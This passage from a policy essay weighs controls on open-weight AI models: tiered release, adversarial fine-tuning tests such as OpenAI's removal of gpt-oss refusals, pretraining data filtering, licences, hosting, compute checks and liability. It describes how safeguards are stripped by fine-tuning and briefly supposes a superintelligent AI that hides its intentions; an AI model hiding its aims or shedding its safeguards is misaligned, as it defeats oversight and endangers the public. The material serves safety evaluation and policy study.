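The fourth premise, that defences will fail, is therefore strongest in biology, while the best evidence for the third, that open models cause harm, comes from hacking. People who cite hacking for one premise and biology for the other have not shown that both hold for the same danger.

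### Concentrated power

Opponents of restrictions also worry about what would happen without strong open models. The signatories of the Microsoft letter warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers. The sudden loss of Fable 5 in June shows this danger is real. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that open weights are possibly the difference between being free yeomen and corporate serfs.

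This is a strong argument against a broad restriction. It is weaker against a limit that affects only a few models, since businesses could still run and modify any model below it. But if the best models of 2028 all exceed the limit, people who insist on independence will have to use worse ones. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some models may never be safe enough to open, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

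Commercial interests are widespread in this dispute. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that benefit from free models. Their arguments still deserve an answer. CrowdStrike signed the letter three months before it reported the Vapor Panda attacks, so it was very likely aware of the risks.

Supporters of openness also claim that it improves security because anyone can examine an open model. Bateman and colleagues point out that programmers can analyse what open-source software does by reading its code, but nobody can yet analyse a model as fully, even with its weights. Outsiders may find a weakness in an open model, but the developer can't patch every copy.

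Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels want developers to open a model only as far as they have shown it to be safe. Under this tiered approach, most models would stay fully open and the most dangerous would go only to verified users. Since no test can rule out methods nobody has invented yet, someone would have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough.

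Anthropic did not sign the industry letter, but said in a statement that it supports "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". Astral Codex Ten quotes the statement and calls it ambiguous. Alexander notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic's condition could soon exclude the strongest of them. The condition would also protect Anthropic from free competitors. Anthropic does restrict access to its own Mythos models for similar reasons, which counts in its favour, but it can still sell them to approved customers, while an open developer can't choose who downloads its weights.

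### Waiting for a limited harm

Alexander doubts that open weights can last, but he opposes spending political effort on restricting them now. He argues that the public resents precautions before a disaster and demands them afterwards, so advocates should push for early action only when acting after the disaster would be too late. He thinks this is true of a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions. But he expects hacking to cause billions of dollars in damage and prompt a ban long before it could bring down the internet.

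He applies similar reasoning to bioterrorism. The median death toll of the attacks in Wikipedia's list is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects governments to panic as soon as an AI-assisted attack kills two people.

Alexander himself raises the main objection, which is that attacks are so rare and AI improves so quickly that no small attack may occur in time to serve as a warning. If people attempt r attacks a year at random, and AI takes t years to go from mildly to extremely dangerous, the chance of no attempt in that period is e^(−rt). For a period of six months, that chance is about 61% with one attempt a year and about 14% with four. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, which would make a warning more likely, but a policy that depends on this is a gamble.

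Waiting until after the first serious attack to impose a ban would also leave the model used in that attack available, because the ban would apply only to future models. People would still need to know that an open model had been involved, and TeamT5's experience shows that investigators often can't tell which model hackers used.

The ARTEX attacks could already be the kind of warning Alexander has in mind. The FBI responded with an alert and security advice, and the US government is not publicly known to have stopped any company from publishing weights since. This suggests that governments may tolerate more harm than he expects before they act, though it doesn't refute his prediction, because the known damage is far below the billions he described.

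### Three different conclusions

People in this debate often confuse three conclusions: that open models need no special rules, that they need special rules above some level of dangerous capability, and that governments should ban them altogether.

A general ban is justified only if the third premise holds for nearly every model, and it doesn't. Most downloads are of models with fewer than a billion parameters, whose marginal risk is mostly negligible. Alexander knows of no AI safety organisation that has made opposing open weights central to its activism. The letter's signatories are right to reject a ban, but rejecting one doesn't answer people who want a narrower rule.

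Having no special rules is reasonable for the great majority of models, but harder to defend for a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen. The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If such a model caused harm, it would be too late for protections because nobody could withdraw the weights.

Special rules above a capability level are the easiest of the three to defend, but the attacks of 2026 are weak evidence for them. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3 by August and thought the model too expensive for hackers to run. Attackers preferred DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would not have covered those, and one low enough to cover them would also cover many useful models whose weights are already public. The case for a capability limit therefore depends on what future open models will be able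 to do, especially in biology.

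## Controls before the weights are published

A limit on dangerous abilities works only if someone checks a model against it while the weights are still private. At that stage, a developer or regulator can still decide who gets the weights, find out what others could modify the model to do, remove some of its abilities, or delay release.

### Releasing models in tiers

The tiered scheme that Özcan and colleagues propose starts with standards. Government safety institutes such as Britain's AISI would set thresholds for dangerous abilities and document the tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers would test each advanced model before release. They could present the results as a safety case, which states exactly what they claim about the model's safety and gives the evidence. How far they open the model would depend on the results:

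- Anyone could download most models, as now.
- Credentialed researchers could download a model that exceeds a threshold but has clear scientific value. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already vet their users in this way.
- In a sandbox, researchers could use a model without receiving its weights.
- Developers would keep the most dangerous models private.

Suppose a company wants to publish a trillion-parameter model. The model is no better at hacking than existing open models. But once testers have trained away its refusals, it helps novices do biology lab work that they couldn't do with the internet alone. This puts it over the threshold and rules out open access. The company can retrain the model without the dangerous material and test it again, or apply for a more restricted tier.

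Say it chooses verified access and 200 laboratories qualify. If each has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak in the first year is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

With ten laboratories, the chance of a leak would be about 5%. One leak is enough to make the model public, so verified access suits a small group better than a whole research field. A sandbox avoids this problem, but the company has to pay for the machines and the supervision, and researchers can't modify the model freely.

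The scheme also needs thresholds that everyone accepts, which don't exist yet. Safety institutes have different priorities, and Singapore's concentrates on particular applications of AI. Companies differ even more. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released Llama 4 without publicly assessing it against the company's own safety framework, while Mistral's framework covered input moderation but not testing for dangerous abilities. One company can therefore publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

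### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

How often a released model refuses harmful requests is a poor measure of what people can do with its weights, but developers of open models used to estimate misuse that way. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead tried to train gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible. The company assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

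OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. The company then trained one version to answer specialist biology questions using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

The biology version became very good at written questions but was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one internal benchmark and did worse on the others. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing.

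The hacking version hardly improved. Without hints, it completed none of the simulated network attacks. It failed mostly because it managed time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches, which have little to do with hacking. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers are working hard to fix these weaknesses in their general models.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions behind the decision to release:

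1. Could an adversary fine-tune the model until it reached OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry or in hacking? In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.
2. Would the release significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group answered no to the first question. On the second, OpenAI found that another open model already matched or came close to gpt-oss's scores on most of the biology tests.

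Outsiders can't fully check the first answer. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them. METR also asked what results would lead OpenAI to rate a model "High". OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

Özcan and colleagues call the comparison with existing models a "moving target" because each open release raises the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI's first question sets an absolute limit, but this protects the public only if the company keeps it fixed.

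DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

### Allowing for later techniques and more compute

OpenAI's hypothetical adversary had a large budget for a criminal but a small one for a company. If an hour on one chip costs $2 and delivers 10^18 FLOP, a million dollars buys 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train gpt-oss-120b. Cursor, by contrast, added three times the compute used to train its Kimi base model. METR points out that its review did not cover a modifier with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result.

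Z.ai showed in August 2026 how much such retraining can improve a model. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai had published in June, but was trained on more tasks with more computing power. It scored 54.4% on the hacking test ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to company figures reported in My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. A tester who examined GLM-5.2 in June against a limit of 50% would have found it well below the limit, but two months later anyone with Z.ai's methods and computers could have retrained the published weights to exceed it.

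A tester could respond by fine-tuning the model with several different amounts of compute, extending the trend to what a large company could afford, and then adding the biggest gain any comparable model has made after release. If that gain were 30 points and the limit were 50%, a developer could publish only models that scored below 20% in the worst-case test. This rule would block many models that nobody would ever make dangerous, and a new technique could still produce a bigger gain than any before it.

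Testers also need to allow for repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that their hacking version would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. Defenders of a live network would probably notice so many failures, but no one would see them if the attacker were looking for flaws in their own copy of open-source code.

### Holding the weights back

A developer or regulator that finds strong hacking abilities in a model can delay publishing the weights and let defenders use the model first. Z.ai did this briefly with GLM-5.3. It launched the model through its own services on 14 August and said the weights would follow in about two weeks, after security checks. Selected partners got early access, and Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users.

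Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told The Standard (*China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*) that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly cited safety as the reason for a delay before. By RedMonk's count, however, a delay of that length is normal for Chinese developers.

The delay also gave defenders little time. Z.ai and Chinese security teams had used Z.ai's systems to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). At launch, Z.ai had publicly disclosed only 53 and was still notifying the affected projects about others. If the projects had fixed none of the rest by then, they would have needed to fix about 170 a day to finish before the weights came out, and users would then have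 had to install the updates.

Checks during the delay before release don't bind people who download the model afterwards. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later found GLM-5.3 close to its own Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark and was able to weaken GLM-5.3's safeguards.

### When a rival doesn't wait

A longer delay gives defenders more time, but only if other developers also wait. Suppose a closed model comes out in month 0, and an open developer finishes an equally capable one four months later. A law could make the open developer wait until six months after the closed model's release, or until six months after it finishes its own model. The table shows when attackers could first download a model this capable.

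| Required delay | Everyone complies | An equally advanced rival ignores the rule | A rival three months behind ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 4 | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| Six months from the closed release | Month 6 | Month 4 | Month 6 |
| Six months from completion | Month 10 | Month 4 | Month 7 |

If an equally advanced rival publishes immediately, the delay protects nobody, and the careful developer loses users to the rival. If the rival is three months behind, the strictest rule gives defenders three extra months but makes the developer wait six months. A national delay therefore makes most sense when the country's own developers are clearly ahead of every open developer abroad. In 2026 the United States did not meet this condition, because its best open models mostly trailed Chinese ones.

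Moonshot released a new flagship model every six months up to Kimi K3. If it had delayed publishing each model's weights by six months, the next model would have been ready by then, and many users would have had little reason to download the older weights.

The benefit of a delay depends on what defenders can do with the time. Some have access to the closed model from month 0, and the delay helps them less than it helps a small software project that depends on the open developer for early access. In biology, where defences take longer to build, a delay is mainly useful for further testing.

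### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also try to make a model safer even if malicious users obtain it. Training a finished model to refuse or forget has worked poorly. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences of this type largely failed.

Filtering the pretraining data works better, because the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might concern biological threats, and in some versions a small AI classifier rechecked some of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the targeted biology and did about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects.

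The filtered models also resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences had withstood. By the rule of thumb for training compute, however, this retraining used less than a thousandth of the compute of the original training, so the experiment doesn't show what a company with Cursor's resources could restore.

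Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a second defence that disrupts how a model processes harmful text, helped with this problem. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested held up when someone both retrained the model and gave it dangerous information.

Later experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, so the model could still learn from the rest of each text. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent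 to training with about a 30th of the compute. These figures measure how much the filtered models failed to learn, not how much work it would take to teach them afterwards.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a второй step: they interrupted pretraining every 50 steps to push the model away from correct predictions of medical text. At about a billion parameters, this model needed 20 times as much retraining as one trained only with filtering before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. At 113 million parameters, it needed three times as much. Performance on general text barely changed, though the larger model lost some ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine. Even 20 times as much retraining is a very small fraction of the original training.

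*DETER* and *Shaping capabilities* both found that their methods became more effective as models grew. If that continues, filtering could work well on the very large models that worry governments most, but nobody has publicly tested it at that scale. Kimi K3 is about 400 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

Other results give reasons for caution about data filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested protein models, which developers usually publish. Retraining restored almost all of the ability that filtering had removed, although larger models needed more compute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that some measurements of their resistance changed when the same model was rewritten in an equivalent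 form. A regulator therefore can't conclude that a model resists retraining just because its developer has proved that it filtered the data.

Filters also remove harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the targeted documents, but more than half of what it removed was harmless, and the developer lost over 8% of its training data. The paper discusses an alternative in which the developer concentrates dangerous knowledge in particular weights and then deletes them. In one experiment, this worked even when the developer had identified only half of the harmful examples.

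Mild filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology data sets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved.

### What Chinese developers have removed

Tencent applied filtering to a large commercial model in November 2026. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company trained Hy4 to find and fix software flaws but left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters (Berliner Zeitung, *Tencent Hy4*), more than a hundred times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Tencent's own specialists found no sign of increased hacking risk and no meaningful help with dangerous biology.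 The company promised to publish a safety report with the weights.

Hacking skills are probably harder to filter out than knowledge of biology. Finding a flaw in order to fix it takes much of the knowledge an attacker needs, and general programming skill supplies a lot of the rest. Z.ai said GLM-5.3's hacking abilities improved faster than expected as the company scaled up later training. Tencent's omissions may therefore make Hy4 less convenient for attackers but not stop others from adding the missing skills. Outside researchers could test this by retraining the published weights, as OpenAI did with its own model.

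Moonshot also reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Ding and Anderson quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, who calls removing such material from training "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not a perfect one.

Alibaba took the most effective step by keeping the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max private, because customers can't retrain the full model without Alibaba's involvement. But it had commercial reasons to do this anyway, so the decision is weak evidence that a company would keep a safety commitment that costs it money.

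### Licences, promises and small developers

Most of these controls are voluntary. A company that commits to worst-case testing can choose the tests, set the threshold and change its mind. This approach is quick and lets methods improve, and OpenAI published more about gpt-oss than any law required. But a commitment binds only the companies that make it, so careful developers bear the expense and delay while others publish first.

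Under a licensing system, a regulator would have to approve a model before its developer could publish the weights. This requirement would apply to every company in the regulator's jurisdiction, careful or careless. The regulator could also refuse approval. The automatic licences for open releases in China's draft export rules seem designed to avoid such refusals. But a regulator might be slow or rely on tests that miss the danger, and it would have no power over a developer abroad.

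A badly designed licence would hurt small developers most, because testing costs don't shrink with the size of the company. If the required tests cost $2 million, they would add 2% to a $100 million training budget but 40% to a $5 million one. If every derivative needed its own licence, most of the hobbyists and start-ups behind the 170,000 published versions of Qwen would have to stop.

Small developers face no penalty for staying out of voluntary commitments. Even a small developer that wants to be careful can't afford an adversarial training run like OpenAI's. Large customers may also begin to demand such tests, which would favour big suppliers even if no law required the tests.

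A narrow licence would avoid most of this burden. It could apply only to models that approach a dangerous capability level, and to derivatives with substantial added training or a clear increase in dangerous ability. A public institute such as AISI could run the worst-case tests at its own expense. Very few small developers would then need a licence, and those that did would mainly lose time.

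## Controls after the weights are published

Nobody can recall a published model, but most people who use one still depend on a company to host the download, rent them machines to run it on, or sell them a product that contains it. A government can find and penalize these companies, so it can impose duties on them. Those duties only affect people who can't easily do without the companies.

### What a licence can forbid

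The developer's licence sets the first conditions on using a published model. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires anyone who redistributes the model to keep a notice naming the licence. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 4 needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse "in its sole discretion", as The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* notes. The licence also incorporates an acceptable use policy, so a banned use breaches the licence.

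Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* bans a broad range of uses, starting with violence, terrorism and the exploitation of children. The Llama 4 version, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, also bans spam, impersonation, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human work. It requires businesses to tell their users about known dangers of their AI systems.

Terms like these make Llama's licence a behavioural-use licence. The research project BigScience wrote another, called a Responsible AI Licence, for its model BLOOM. The Apache and MIT licences were written for ordinary software and contain no such limits, and the Open Source Initiative doesn't approve licences that exclude particular fields of use. Some developers, such as Alibaba with Qwen, publish a model under Apache and post a separate list of banned uses on their website. Chae and colleagues argue that the Apache 2.0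 licence often overrides such a list, because it grants broad rights without requiring anyone to accept further terms.

Most licences for popular models don't restrict how the models are used. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, 61.4% had permissive licences, and only 21.2% had a use policy that the model card mentioned. Meta has also moved towards permissive licensing. It released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), so using that model to send spam doesn't breach Meta's licence, though it may be illegal.

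Restrictions are also hard to enforce. A copyright licence works because copying without permission is illegal, but weights may not qualify for copyright, which requires a human author. If they don't, the developer has to rely on contract law, which binds only people who agreed to the terms. Someone who gets the file from a friend hasn't agreed to them, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

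Developers disclose little about how often they try to enforce their use policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Stanford CRFM, 2024) reports that ten leading developers all published their prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. The developer of a closed model can cancel a user's account. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the Llama 3 terms, Meta can terminate the licence of someone who breaches it, but that person still has the model. To stop the researchers who built the military chatbot ChatBIT on Llama, Meta would have needed a court with power over institutions linked to the Chinese army. A licence has more effect on a company whose lawyers read the terms before it builds a product.

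### What hosting sites can do

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and has over 18 million users. It can delete a model, leave it out of search results, put a warning on its page, or require people to log in and accept terms before they download it. Chae and colleagues recommend such measures, including removing models that people repeatedly misuse.

Whether deletion works depends mostly on how many people already have a copy. Suppose one downloader in 10,000 would repost a deleted model elsewhere. If 50,000 people have downloaded it, the chance that nobody reposts it is e^(−5), or less than 1%. If only 200 people have, the chance is 98%. A site can remove an obscure derivative from circulation, but not a popular base model. But as long as the base model is available, someone else can modify it the same way again.

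A login requirement creates a record of who downloaded the weights, which may deter people who would have to give their real names. It doesn't affect copies that downloaders pass on, and rules for Hugging Face wouldn't bind foreign sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annual revenue, which Fortune (2026) reports as roughly $150 million. The year before, Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly because it didn't want a single dominant investor. Huang (2026) promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips.

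Jensen Huang made that promise as Nvidia's chief executive. His resignation in November raised doubts about the company's commitment to open models, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* reports that he was back by early December. A binding condition on the merger would be safer than one executive's promise, and there is still time to impose it, because Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

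Nvidia has little commercial reason to remove models, because it earns money when people run them. It calls itself the largest contributor of open models to Hugging Face. In December it announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing models' risks. If Hugging Face based its warning labels on those tests, Nvidia would be grading competitors' models alongside its own. Nvidia also needs the US government's permission to sell advanced chips in some countries, so it might agree to remove a Chinese model more readily than an independent Hugging Face would.

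### Where a model's history gets lost

Hosting sites also hold much of the public information about which model came from which, in model cards that developers write themselves. In Chae and colleagues' sample of the 500 most downloaded models, taken on 11 January 2026, 85% had a stated licence.

About three-quarters of the models had some safety information, but the researchers searched for keywords, so a one-line warning could count. Information security terms appeared for 288 models, and terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers appeared for 256. Meta and Google tended to include more of this information than Qwen's developers. Many model cards gave general disclaimers without describing the tests behind them or the ways the model had failed. The study doesn't show how the other three million or so models compare.

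Each time someone modifies a model and publishes the result, more of its history can disappear. Suppose a developer publishes a base model with safety test results and a list of banned uses, and three others build on it in turn:

| Step | What happens | What the next user may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A start-up fine-tunes the model on medical questions, with answers from a second model | That a second model shaped the answers, and whether the safety results still hold |
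| 2 | An anonymous user removes the refusals and uploads the result under a new name | Who made the change, and which uses the first developer banned |
| 3 | A software company builds the result into a product for clinics | That the product contains any of the earlier models |

The start-up names the base model and copies its safety results, but doesn't repeat the tests. The anonymous user names only the start-up's model, so the link to the base model is lost if the start-up deletes its page. The software company shows customers only its own brand, as Cursor did at first with Composer 2. If each of the three has an 80% chance of passing on the base model's name, the clinics have about a 51% chance of receiving it (0.8³).

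Copying the whole card doesn't solve the problem. *Optime 30B*, a model uploaded by arpecious, carries Meta's card for Muse Glimmer, which lists Meta's laboratory as the author. A reader can identify the base model, but if the uploader changed the weights, Meta's description may no longer fit them.

Chae and colleagues suggest signed model cards, and software that copies a model's history to each derivative. A developer could run the weights through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if even one weight changes. The developer would put the code on the card and sign the card with a private digital key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. Each derivative's card would also include the code of the model it was built from.

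In the example, the start-up then couldn't alter the first developer's test results without invalidating the signature. But nothing would force the anonymous user to include the parent's code. Signed records mainly help companies that want to be honest or are legally required to be.

Comparing weights can expose someone who hides a model's origin. Light fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Suppose the change is 5% of the size of the original weights and in an unrelated direction. Cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, is then

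1/√(1 + 0.05²) ≈ 0.999

For two sets of a billion independent random weights, the figure would typically be within about 0.00003 of zero. Trained weights aren't random, but the gap is large enough for the comparison to be useful. Someone trying to cheat can reorder a model's internal units without changing what it does, so the tester has to undo any reordering before comparing the weights.

This test requires both models' weights, so outsiders couldn't have used it on Composer 2, whose weights Cursor keeps private. It also can't detect distillation, because distillation doesn't copy weights.

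### What providers of computing power can see

Many people rent the computers they use to run or retrain large models. A government could require the companies that rent them out to verify the identities of large customers, keep records and report unusually large jobs. How much these rules would catch depends on which jobs need a data centre. The table uses the same assumption as before, that an hour on one chip costs $2 and delivers 10^18 FLOP. Its figures for running Kimi K3 also assume servers with eight chips and 141 gigabytes of memory per chip.

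| Job | Requirement | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Running Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters | 15 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter | A good laptop or desktop |
| Fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens, five times over | 9 × 10^18 FLOP, or 9 chip-hours ($18) | A powerful desktop, in about four days |
| Running Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters | 1.4 to 2.8 terabytes | At least two or three servers |
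| Cursor's own training for Composer 2 | 1.3 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP ($25 million to $35 million) | 10,000 chips for about two months |

The desktop estimate assumes the computer runs at a tenth of the data-centre chip's speed and trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights to save memory.

A criminal could attempt one intrusion on their own hardware but might rent machines for a large hacking campaign. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At two FLOP per parameter per token, a model of Muse Glimmer's size would need 84 chip-hours to do that. Attacking 200 targets in 11 days, with the same amount of reading per target, would keep about 64 chips busy. The real numbers could be much lower, because software can reuse its work on text the model has already read.

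A rule could require providers to report any training job above 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $200,000. It would cover Cursor's training, which was more than 100 times the threshold, and the million-dollar attacker that OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss. It would miss the $18 job, which is about 11,000 times too small. Customers could split a large job between several providers, so the providers would have to share records. These checks require a customer's identity and the size of the job but not the customer's data, which matters to users who chose an open model for privacy.

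*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies twenty ways to govern AI models while people are using them. Six monitor use, seven verify that the monitoring is accurate, and seven restrict what a model or customer can do. Major providers already sell the basic technology for fifteen, including account identification, usage metering, rate limits and remote shutdown. A second person re-rated seven for readiness and agreed with Ansari on five.

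A method can be available and still protect poorly. Ansari also rates each method against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles, such as the user or the company running the model. Account identification is adequate against two, partly adequate against two, inadequate against two and irrelevant to the other six. None of the twenty methods is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls inside a model, but controls on the provider's platform may survive.

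These ratings are probably too optimistic for open models. Ansari's evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and is mainly about services where the provider runs the model. A company that rents out bare machines can see who pays and how many chips they use, but often can't see which model they run. Ansari treats models on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage and doesn't rate them separately.

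Some providers will have to check their customers more closely anyway, because the American chip rule of November 2026 requires some foreign data centres to know whether a Chinese company is behind an account. Some criminals would still get past these checks by using front companies or stolen account keys.

### Liability for those who deploy a model

The company that puts a derivative into a product is usually the easiest to find. Suppose the software company in the example sells its product to a clinic, and the product recommends a fatal dose. The patient's family has no way to pursue the anonymous modifier. The base developer may have disclaimed responsibility, as Meta does in the Llama 3 licence, which ConductAtlas summarises as placing sole responsibility for use on the licensee. The licensee must also indemnify Meta. Such terms don't bind the family, who never agreed to them, but the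 terms can determine which company ultimately pays.

Liability gives the software company a reason to test. If testing costs $50,000 and lowers the chance of a $10 million claim from 2% to 1%, it saves $100,000 on average. But a start-up with only $1 million can't lose more than that, so the same test saves the start-up only $10,000 on average, and skipping it makes financial sense. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, because insurers could charge more for untested products.

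The law is less settled than this example suggests. Ansari cites Kontosis's argument that the EU's AI Act leaves responsibility for harm from deployed models largely unresolved. Williams and colleagues, whom Ansari also cites, would try voluntary guidance, and duties on the original developers, before regulating the companies that adapt their models. That order makes sense when the original developer is nearby and cooperative, but it offers less protection when the base model comes from a foreign company with no local office or when an anonymous user has removed the model's safeguards.

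Strict liability could also push businesses towards closed models, because they could try to share liability with a supplier that still controls the system. A milder rule would make a company liable only if it had failed to test its version or ignored a warning about the base model. This rule would be fair only if the company could find out which base model its version was built on.

Customers could insist on the same information. The plan under discussion in Washington would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but a model from any country can have weak safeguards. A hospital group could require every software supplier to name its base model, provide safety test results for the exact version it sells and report any change of base model. This would cost much less than a worst-case test like OpenAI's. Governments can set the same requirements when they buy software,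 and the United States has used purchasing rules to exclude some Chinese models. Such rules affect only companies that want government contracts.

The EU could require modifiers below its one-third threshold to name the base model, without classifying them as providers. This would add little work even for a hobbyist.

### Who is within reach

The table ranks these controls from most to least useful against misuse. The ratings are judgements based on the assumption that governments make the first four controls compulsory.

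| Control | Large firms | Small firms | Determined criminals | Foreign states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by computing providers | Strong | Weak, since few jobs are large enough | Partial | Weak |
| Liability and purchasing rules | Strong | Moderate | None | None |
| Removal and gating by hosting sites | Moderate | Moderate | Delay at most | None |
| Records of descent | Strong | Moderate | Weak | None |
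| Licences | Moderate | Weak | None | None |

Provider checks rank first because they are the only control here that could make a large criminal operation noticeably harder. If the main concern is careless products, liability and purchasing rules should rank first, followed closely by records of descent, which help show who changed what. Licences rank last because developers often can't see a breach, and many have chosen licences that allow any use.

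Foreign states are the hardest to reach with these controls, because a spy agency with its own data centre needs neither Hugging Face nor rented computers. Foreign companies that rent the computers they train on, as Moonshot does, are easier to reach, but the controls would affect only their future models.

A criminal with a 30-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer can also avoid all five controls once the download is complete. For now, the main limit on that person is the model's limited capability, but developers keep making small models more capable by distilling larger ones.

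## Whether countries could agree on common limits

Controls imposed after release don't reach foreign states or anyone who already has the weights, and delaying a release protects nobody if an equally advanced rival publishes first. Both problems would shrink if the United States and China, whose companies make the strongest open models, held back the same kinds of weights. This would last only if each government had a reason to keep restricting releases even when it could gain by stopping.

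### When restraint can last

In the one-round game, a country that puts leadership first permits open release whatever its rival does. But governments face the choice again with every generation of models, and each can respond to what the other did last time.

Suppose both countries start by restricting, and each threatens to permit releases for good once the other does. Mutual restraint is worth 3 per round. A country that breaks the deal gets 4 once and 2 in every later round. Let w be the weight a government gives the next round compared with the present one, so that the round after next counts for w², and so on. Keeping the deal pays if

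3 + 3w + 3w² + … ≥ 4 + 2w + 2w² + …

The left side adds up to 3/(1 − w) and the right side to 4 + 2w/(1 − w). Multiplying both by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 4 − 2w, or

w ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2

A government must therefore care about the next generation of models at least half as much as about this one. That is a modest condition, but the figure of one half depends on treating the rankings as amounts. If breaking the deal were worth 7 instead of 4, the required weight, w, would be at least (7 − 3)/(7 − 2), or 0.8. And a government that expected the next model to settle the race would expect no later rounds, so the threat of losing them wouldn't restrain it.

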